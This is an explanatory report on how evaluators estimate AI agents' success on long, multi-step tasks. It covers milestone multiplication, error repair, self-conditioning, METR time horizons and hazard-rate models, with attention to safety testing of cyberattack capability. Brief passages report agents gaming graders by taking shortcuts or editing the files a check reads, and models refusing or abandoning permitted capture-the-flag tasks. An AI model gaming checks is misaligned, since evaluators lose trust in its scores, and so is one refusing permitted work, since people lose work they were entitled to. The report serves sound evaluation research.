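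Expert best-of-N estimates the agent's chance of passing milestones that it never passes unaided. At every turn, the model generates N actions, and the evaluators sort them from most to least probable under the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that looks like progress. Picking the i-th action counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)). If the expert picks the first action, then the first again, then the third, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or one in 48.

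The expert method's factor for each turn is never more than a half, even when every proposed action is fine. An agent that almost never fails a task with twenty trivial turns would therefore get an estimated success rate of at most about one in a million. In the test, all ten estimates were too low, some of them far too low. One of the easiest tasks was to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the expert method estimated 0.4%.

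*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* suggests a replacement called the Expert Completion Ratio. At each turn, the expert uses the share of proposed actions that would make progress as the success rate, then continues from the best action. This gave 98% on the doubling task and was much closer to the true rates overall, but it was still well off on some tasks (24% against 58% for the freon task under strict grading). It also treats every unhelpful action as if it made the whole task fail, which makes less sense as agents get better at recovering from mistakes.

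For a safety test, underestimating a model's abilities is the worse error, since someone might release a dangerous model as a result. In Phuong's "Implement paper" task, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, and the team put the chance of success in one complete attempt below one in 2,700. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those forty failures for an agent that keeps trying. They counted each try at a single milestone separately and asked, at 97.5% confidence, how many tries the agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%.

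The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The record covers 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. Forty failures are still consistent with a success rate of nearly 9% at each milestone, and an agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes, even with failures between them, while one that starts over needs four in a row. Real attacks probably fall somewhere between these two cases, because an intruder usually still has the stolen password after a failed login but may lose access to the machine.

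Both figures assume that the agent does no better in the real world than it did from the prepared starting points, and that it can't skip a milestone or find another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the tests don't check this. Højmark's results suggest that the assumption about routes, at least, is often wrong.

### False passes and false failures

All of these calculations assume that the evaluators' marks are correct, but an agent can earn credit without doing the task (a false pass) or lose credit for reasons other than lack of ability (a false failure).

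Shortcuts are the main source of false passes. In one example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a check that looks only at the waypoints would accept a driving route. Agents can also edit the files or browser data that the check reads. Partial credit creates more opportunities for false passes, because every checkpoint is another check to fool. *OSWorld 2.0* looked for such gaps by having a coding agent write tests of the scoring, having two people complete each task, and then watching how several strong agents attempted it. It also looked for false failures, such as a correct answer that lost marks for harmless formatting.

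If a broken environment makes a task impossible, every run is a false failure. Li and colleagues guard against this by requiring a reference solution that earns full marks on each task, but the server could still fail to respond in a later run.

Refusals are harder to spot from the score alone. A team at AISI analysed the transcripts (the full logs of messages, commands and outputs) from 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. One model did almost nothing but apologise and decline in about 30% of its attempts. It typed its refusals into the flag-submission tool, which it used 60,000 times over 710 attempts. Three other models tended to start work and later give up, declaring the task impossible or writing instructions for a user who wasn't there. The newest models rarely gave up like this, although one of them triggered its developer's usage-policy warning in 31% of attempts.

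The team started by reading a sample of failed attempts. They then compared the lengths of all the transcripts, which showed the refusals as a cluster about 800 messages long, and searched for stock phrases. For vaguer behaviour, such as giving up, they had another language model label each message in a smaller sample. This cost about £30 per question for 90 transcripts, so such checks are fairly affordable. But the team only spot-checked the labels by hand, and AISI couldn't tell how many of the affected tasks the models would have solved if they had tried.

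How evaluators should count refusals depends on what they want to measure. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, succeeds in 20 and refuses in 30. Refusals count as failures when measuring how the public version handles direct requests, so its success rate is 20%. For an estimate of what the model can do, the 30 refusals are missing data. Leaving them out gives 20 of 70, or 29%, but this assumes that the refused tasks were no harder or easier than the rest. The true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. Rerunning the refused tasks with the safeguards off would narrow that range.

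A run that succeeded through a shortcut shouldn't count as a pass, but the agent might have managed the task without it, so the best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. With only ten runs, a single correction can noticeably change the completion rate. If one of three successes turned out to be false, the rate would drop from 30% to 20%, and if one of the seven failures came from a crashed server, leaving it out would raise the rate from 30% to 33%.

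Evaluators should read both the failed and the successful runs. They will find only reasons to raise the score if they read just the failures, or to lower it if they read just the successes. They should also decide which runs to exclude before they see how the exclusions change the result.

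## Why multiplying step probabilities misleads

The milestone method estimates how often an agent will finish a task by multiplying its success rates at each step. This is quick, but it depends on assumptions that agents often violate, so the estimate can be several times too low or too high.

### The basic formula

Suppose a task has n steps, all of them necessary, and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If the result of one step has no effect on the others, the chances multiply, just as they do for repeated runs in pass^k:

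P(all n steps right) = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error. Its chance falls below one half at 69 steps. Taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent succeeds at any chosen rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Length at which success falls below 50% | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 3% |
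| 95% | 14 steps | 19% |
| 98% | 35 steps | 52% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 72% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 97% |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% per step takes the agent from 35 steps to 69. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress. In one of their tests, models had to look up numbers in a list and add them all in a single answer. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers while getting at least 80% of its totals right, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made one error in about 9,800 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 one in about 1,900. Both models would then be more than 99.9% accurate per addition, so a short test would hardly have separated them.

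The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that success at one step doesn't change the odds at another, and that a single error ruins the run. (If steps take equal time, it also implies a constant hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far.)

### Trying the formula on The Last Ones

In AISI's April results, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps and finished all 32 in 3 in 10 runs. If 22/32, or 69%, were the success rate per step, the chance of finishing would be 0.6875^32, or about six in a million, and AISI would have needed roughly 160,000 runs to expect one success.

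It is a mistake to count steps that the agent never attempted as failures. An agent that stops after step 17 has failed only step 18, because it never attempted the later steps.

Working backwards from the completion rate gives a more sensible figure. The 32nd root of 0.3 is 0.963, so an agent that passes 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of runs. If every run stops at its first failure, the average number of steps completed is

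p + p² + p³ + … + p^32

which comes to about 18 when p is 0.963. Mythos Preview averaged 22. The formula also implies that unfinished runs should stop after about 12 steps on average, whereas Mythos Preview's stopped after nearly 18. Its failures therefore came later than the formula predicts, perhaps because the early steps are easier. But with only ten runs, chance alone typically moves the average by nearly four steps, so this is weak evidence.

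A better estimate of p uses all the steps the agent attempted. If each unfinished run passed every step up to the one that stopped it, the ten runs contain 220 passes and seven failures, a success rate of 96.9%. The formula then predicts that 37% of runs finish and that the average run completes about 20 steps. Chance could easily explain the difference between these predictions and AISI's figures. The results on The Last Ones are therefore consistent with the formula but give it little support.

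The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and never finished, gives a success rate of 94.1% per step and a predicted completion rate of 14%. With that completion rate, all ten runs would fail about one time in five. AISI reported in May that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs, which implies a success rate of 98.4% per step. By this calculation, less than five percentage points per step separate an agent that usually fails from one that usually succeeds.

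These rates depend on how finely the designers divided the attack, so they aren't fixed properties of the agents. McFadyen and colleagues group the 32 steps into nine milestones, and a 30% completion rate corresponds to 87.5% per milestone. If each step took 100 commands, the same completion rate would correspond to 99.96% per command, or about one error in every 2,700 commands. An agent that works by trial and error makes mistakes far more often than that. The formula can fit the evaluators' steps only because each step includes many small failures from which the agent recovered.

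### Unequal steps

The payroll agent from earlier sections passes the first three steps every time, step 4 in six runs out of ten, and step 5 in three of the six runs that reach it. Multiplying 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 gives the observed 30%, because each rate comes from runs that had passed the earlier steps. But the average of the five rates is 82%, and 0.82^5 is 37%. Raising the average rate to the power of the number of steps always overstates the product when the rates differ, so one hard step can make a chain much harder than the average suggests.

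Unequal steps could also explain AISI's figures. Suppose Mythos Preview always passed every step of The Last Ones except step 19, which it passed 30% of the time. It would finish 30% of runs and complete 22.2 steps on average, which matches the published results slightly better than equal steps do.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If all the steps are equally hard, adding 32 more would cut the completion rate from 37% to 13%. If step 19 is the only obstacle, adding 32 steps that the agent can always do would leave the rate at 30%, and a single hint at step 19 could raise it to 100%. On Cooling Tower, the office-IT sections stopped the April checkpoint even though the chain has only seven steps.

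### Errors that the agent can repair

In the basic formula every error is fatal. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a simple alternative in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error that the agent might still repair, or irreversibly failed. Three rates govern what happens at each step:

- q is the chance that a clean run picks up an error.
- r is the chance that the agent repairs a contaminated run.
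- b is the chance that a contaminated run fails for good.

If C is the probability that the run is clean and X the probability that it is contaminated, then after one more step

new C = (1 − q)C + rX

new X = qC + (1 − r − b)X

and the remaining probability is failure. Take q = 3% and b = 5%, the values that Wang and colleagues chose for illustration. If the agent never repairs anything, only 11% of runs are still alive after 100 steps, and just 5% are clean. If it repairs a contaminated run 25% of the time at each step, 64% are alive and 58% are clean. The agent makes errors at the same rate in both cases.

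Repair helps this much because the agent is five times as likely to fix an error as to fail from it, so only one error in six becomes fatal. An agent that makes an error every 33 steps therefore lasts about as long as one that makes an error about every 200 steps but can't repair any. An evaluator who measured only the agent's error rate would badly underestimate how long a task it could complete.

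Repair rates also vary a lot with the kind of error. A failed login produces an error message, but copying the wrong database does not. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, found that most of them eventually recovered from explicit errors, though not always efficiently. The game rejected one model's choice of building site 468 times, and the model made only seven successful placements. The agents did worse when no error message prompted them to act, and they often left out small final steps.

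Longer tasks may also make repair harder. *SkillHorizon* (2026) measured how often five models fixed a failed goal within seven further checks. When the workload was about 16 times larger, the average rate fell from 87.9% to 73.0%, and each model's rate fell. Allowing seven checks instead of three raised the average by only about 3.5 percentage points at either size. A recovery model that applies a constant repair rate from short tasks would therefore overestimate recovery on long ones.

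Wang and colleagues also used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. They tried to respond to a problem in 34 runs but never fully removed the error. Typically they changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. These runs show how repair can fail but not how often, because a run in which the agents fixed their error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also reports that agents seldom notice or recover from their first mistake, but calls this finding only directional because it comes from smaller samples.

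### Errors that lead to more errors

An uncorrected error may also make the agent worse at later steps. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task in which every step was easy and required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

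Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models that answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error didn't make every later turn count as wrong.

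The decline might have come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when every earlier answer was right, so length explained some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

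Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in it rose.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, largely avoided the problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, and the software removed their old reasoning before each new turn, which may have reduced the influence of earlier turns. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers. An agent on a cyber range needs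 the passwords and network map it collected earlier, so it can't ignore its history and the protection may be weaker.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is suggestive but harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues estimate from annotated records of failed runs that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such runs were correct is a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues cite an older coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. That doesn't prove that the first failure caused the later ones, since difficult edits are more likely to fail repeatedly.

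Self-conditioning can't make flawless runs rarer, though, because it only begins after an error. Suppose an agent gets the first of two steps right 90% of the time, and gets the second right 90% of the time after a success but only 50% after a failure. Its average success rate on the second step is 86%, and multiplying that by the first step's 90% gives 77%. But the true chance of getting both right is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In runs that already contain an error, self-conditioning makes further errors more likely and recovery less likely.

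### Linked tasks that went better than predicted

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, compared the formula with results on long chains. They built simulated web services in which an agent has to do things like renew an expired login, correct a rejected request and report a value. Each service had a series of up to 20 subtasks, and the team tested 19 models on individual subtasks and on chains of them.

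GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. The formula predicts a pass rate of 0.949^20, or 35%, on the 20-subtask chains, but GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of them. Across all 19 models, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. The pooled figures leave out two of the 11 services with full-length chains, because no model passed the full chain on either. Including them would lower the observed rate to 60.9%.

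Part of the gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues check only the last subtask in a chain and the earlier ones that later work depends on. Successful runs of 20 subtasks used a median of 14 tool calls, less than one per subtask, so the agents probably skipped some of the work and effectively completed fewer than 20 steps. The formula would predict GPT-5.5's 72.7% for a chain of about six necessary steps.

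A difficult final answer on two of the nine remaining services caused most of the failures. Of the 219 failed runs on the nine services, 169 made all the required changes and failed only because the final answer was wrong, incomplete or missing, and 167 of those runs were on these two services. On the other seven, length made little difference, as the models passed about 92% of the 20-subtask chains and 93% of single subtasks.

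Wan and colleagues also think that an agent that succeeds at one subtask is more likely to succeed at others in the same run. Their pooled prediction already uses separate success rates for each model and service, so differences in model ability or service difficulty can't explain the gap. Any remaining correlation must come from differences between runs. The published results don't show how much of the gap is due to correlation and how much to grading. If a risk model multiplies the success rates of an attack's stages, either could make it understate an agent's chance of finishing.

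### Whether correlated errors make success rarer

*Beyond pass@1* makes the opposite claim, that correlated errors make success on long tasks much rarer than p^n. It argues that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so errors come in clusters. For a task of T steps, each with error rate ε, and errors whose positive correlation has strength ρ, it gives this upper limit:

P(all steps right) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

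The limit falls as the correlation gets stronger. But a task with two steps is enough to show that it is wrong. For two steps with the same success rate,

P(both right) = p² + covariance

where the covariance is positive if successes tend to occur together. Say the agent gets each step right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both right 81% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, it either gets both right or both wrong, so it succeeds 90% of the time. The formula in *Beyond pass@1* says that this can't exceed 75%.

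The derivation starts from the correct observation that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run. But if the average number of errors stays the same, clustering them in some runs leaves fewer for the others, so more runs have many errors and more also have none.

The same reasoning applies to longer tasks when some runs simply go better than others, perhaps because the agent happened to choose a good approach at the start. Suppose an agent passes 99.9% of steps in half of its runs and 92.7% in the other half, for an average of 96.3%. On a 32-step task it would finish 97% of the good runs and 9% of the bad ones, or 53% overall. Using the average success rate would give only 30%. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. The curve p^n bends upwards, so the average of p^n over many runs is at least as high as p^n calculated from the average p:

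average of p^n ≥ (average of p)^n

With three or more steps, flawless runs can be rarer than p^n even when every pair of errors is positively correlated. But this can't happen if the correlation comes only from some runs having a higher success rate than others.

The data in *Beyond pass@1* don't clearly support its claim either. The paper treats a long task as equivalent to four short ones and gives the example of Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. The formula predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, on long tasks, and the model achieved 22.2%. But eight of the ten models in the study did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. On medium tasks, which the paper treats as two short ones, six of the ten did worse. The comparison is also rough, because the longer tasks weren't made by joining short ones together.

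The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. *Beyond pass@1* also cites this as a sign of correlated errors, but a simpler explanation is that the first subtask of a long task is harder.

### When long tasks do worse than the formula

Long tasks can still succeed less often than p^n predicts if the agent's success rate at each step is lower in the chain than in separate tests. Jensen's inequality doesn't rule this out, because it compares runs with the same average success rate per step.

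A chain can add work that no single step contains. Sinha and colleagues found that models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding them separately, but made more errors when they had to do both and keep a running total. Steps can also compete for the same token budget. If an agent uses most of its budget to pass step 3 of the payroll attack, it has less left for steps 4 and 5. Early success then makes later failure more likely, and the probability of a flawless run can be lower than p^n.

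*R-Horizon* (2025) found that models can solve far fewer chains of mathematics problems than multiplying step probabilities predicts. It linked existing problems so that each answer supplied a number needed in the next, and counted a chain as correct only if every answer was right. On problems from a 2025 competition, DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems. Multiplication predicts 51% for chains of five, but the model solved 24.6%. Qwen3-235B also fell far short on those problems, with 29% against a predicted 67%. On the previous year's competition, however, it came close to the prediction, with 69% against 72%.

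The models tended to spend too much of their reasoning on the early problems, often stopped before answering every problem, and rarely went back to check earlier answers. They had to solve the whole chain in a single response, whereas an agent can run a command and see whether it worked, so agents may not fall short by as much.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. A single correction factor won't fix the formula, because GPT-5.5 finished twice as many chains as predicted on *APIFlow-Bench*, while DeepSeek-R1 finished half as many as predicted on *R-Horizon*. Evaluators need to test whole chains, or at least measure each step from the state the agent is actually in when it gets there.

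Training can also change a model's performance on chains with little change on single steps. *R-Horizon* reports on a small model that solved 93.6% of single problems from a mathematics benchmark but only 11.8% of chains of eight problems. After training on chains of four, it solved 94.6% of single problems and 50.6% of the eight-problem chains. When it was trained on single problems instead, it solved 95.6% of single problems but only 8.4% of the eight-problem chains. A safety evaluation that tested only separate steps would have rated the model trained on single problems slightly higher, although the model trained on chains was six times as likely to finish a chain of eight.

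## Time horizons and whether failure grows likelier during a task

A step on The Last Ones isn't equivalent to a step on Cooling Tower, so step counts can't show how agents have improved across many kinds of task. Evaluators often convert results into human working time instead. The best-known conversion comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reports a time horizon for each model it tests, usually the length of task, in hours of human work, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

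### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four stages:

1. Time people on each task. METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
2. Run the agent on each task, usually six or eight times, and have a program grade every run as a pass or a fail.
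3. Fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR couldn't get a valid human completion time for all of them. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead.

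The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time. If a task takes people a time t, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the h and β that best fit each model's results. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

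In an analysis METR published in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is 0.099, so the 80% horizon is 0.099 times 12 hours, or about 71 minutes. The horizon reported for the same model and the same runs could therefore be 12 hours or 71 minutes, depending on the success rate chosen.

An agent could reach a 50% success rate by passing every task half the time, or by always passing half of the tasks and always failing the rest. METR's results fall between these two patterns. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

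### What a horizon does not measure

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, by how long those tasks take people. Many readers mistake it for the length of time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in an hour or two. An agent could also run for days on a task it never completes.

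METR times people who are new to the work, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who already knows the software could do a "two-hour" task much faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's time.

Horizons also vary with the type of work. Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the original study's main authors, notes that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A horizon of several hours on programming tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long a task an agent can do in other settings, such as clicking through an office program.

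### METR's estimates and their uncertainty

Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from that update that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, roughly 600 times GPT-4's horizon.

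Time horizons have also started growing faster. In January 2026, METR calculated that they had doubled every 196 days, or about 6.4 months, since 2019. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the latest models.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa warned readers to take that interval seriously, saying the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. These errors hardly affect the long-run trend, because an error of a factor of two shifts the estimated date of reaching a given horizon by one doubling time, which is only a few months.

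The intervals have widened because the tasks are nearly too short to measure current models. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes people more than 30 hours. If an agent passes most of the longest ones, there is no data on the length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR has therefore warned on its results page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The November update added longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for these as estimates, so the working-week figure may well be no more precise than the earlier ones.

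Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, examined how much the figures for Opus 4.6 depend on the analysis. The choice of tasks mattered most. Using only METR's private tasks reduces the time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, because it excludes a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are genuine.

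Figures for how long tasks take humans are another source of error. Barry calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are particularly likely to be too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although Barry found that the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

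The shape of the curve can also affect the horizon estimates in odd ways. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the model's results had improved. The logistic formula predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it reaches 50% later. Without them, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

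Most of the reasonable alternatives Barry tried gave recent models a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon, though the estimates generally stayed within METR's published intervals. METR may therefore be overstating recent models' 50% horizons and understating their 80% horizons.

### Whether the 80% horizons are ten times too long

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are too long by about a factor of ten. Some one-hour tasks are much harder for an agent than others, so an 80% horizon could mean either the length at which the agent passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it passes 80% of runs on randomly chosen tasks. An agent that passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time can do at most 20 percentage points better on an easy task but up to 80 points worse on a hard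 one. Its success rate on random tasks of that length is therefore likely to be below 80%, and the tasks would have to be shorter for it to reach 80%.

Moss fitted a model from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss thought METR's method measured success on tasks of average difficulty, and so would badly mislead anyone who wanted to predict an agent's success on a random task.

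Kwa and Barry replied in the comments that METR's figures are closer to measuring success on randomly chosen tasks. METR fits its curve to the runs on all tasks, easy and hard, so differences in difficulty already affect the success rates and make the curve shallower. Moss admitted misdescribing METR's method, but still doubted that a simple logistic curve could average over tasks correctly.

Barry had also built a model that gives each task its own difficulty, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. Barry guessed that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had been timed with people, and Barry was surprised that critics didn't pay more attention to this.

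The evidence favours METR on whether 80% horizons are ten times too long. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a statistical model in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, then averaged over the tasks, as Moss recommends. For the strongest AI models, this gave almost the same success curves as a plain logistic formula with one slope shared by all AI models. If the horizons were ten times too long, the two sets of curves would have been far apart.

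Nguyen and Fithian instead criticize METR's assumption that difficulty for an agent rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming a steady rise, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. On tasks left out of the fitting, their statistical models predicted results better than the logistic formula on all 12 of their measures, mostly because of better predictions for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

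The flat stretch doesn't affect today's strongest models much, because their horizons are far above 30 minutes. But difficulty might level off or rise sharply again on longer tasks, and a formula with a steady rise wouldn't capture either change. Kwa had already recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one for each model and found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single curve shape for all the models, which needs less data.

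### AISI's horizons for cyber tasks

AISI uses a similar method on its short, self-contained cyber tasks, but focuses on the 80% horizon and limits each run to 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimated that, with that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual result. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

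AISI can't say how far above the trend these two models are, because its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. These results put a rough lower bound on the models' time horizons but almost no upper bound.

The token limit makes the horizons shorter than they would be with a normal budget. AISI keeps the limit because it makes models comparable, and because without it the models pass so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI's figures therefore understate what the strongest models can do, and AISI has only six long tasks, too few to measure by how much.

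### Ord's half-life

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its hazard rate would then be constant, and

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula p^n with human working time in place of steps. It resembles radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

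Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the half-life, or 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32h, the 90% horizon 0.15h, and the 99% horizon about 0.0145h. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close given the uncertainty. Ord judged that the formula fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two.

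The people whom METR timed didn't fit the pattern of a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so under that pattern they would succeed 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) Their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

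### The case for a declining hazard

Ord changed position in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts the typical value of k at about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

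With k at 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the amount of completed work doubles. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But its 99% horizon would be about 3 seconds instead of 52.

A declining hazard would suggest that an agent that has survived the early part of a task has understood the problem and will probably finish. That would be encouraging for people who want agents to do long tasks, but it would also make long attacks more worrying. It would also contrast with Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors can lead to more errors.

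### Why the curve cannot show how the hazard changes

The calculation assumes that all tasks of a given length are equally hard. If they aren't, a constant hazard on each task can look like a declining hazard overall.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours for a certain agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. On one-hour tasks the agent succeeds 93% of the time if they are easy and 50% if they are hard, or 72% on average. The averages for other lengths follow in the same way:

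| Length of task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% |
| 7 hours | 62% | 0.8% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% |

The hazard is constant within each task, but the averages alone suggest that the agent has a 28% chance of failing in the first hour and only a 7% chance of failing in the eighth, if it gets that far. The average rate falls because almost all the successes on eight-hour tasks come from easy ones. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

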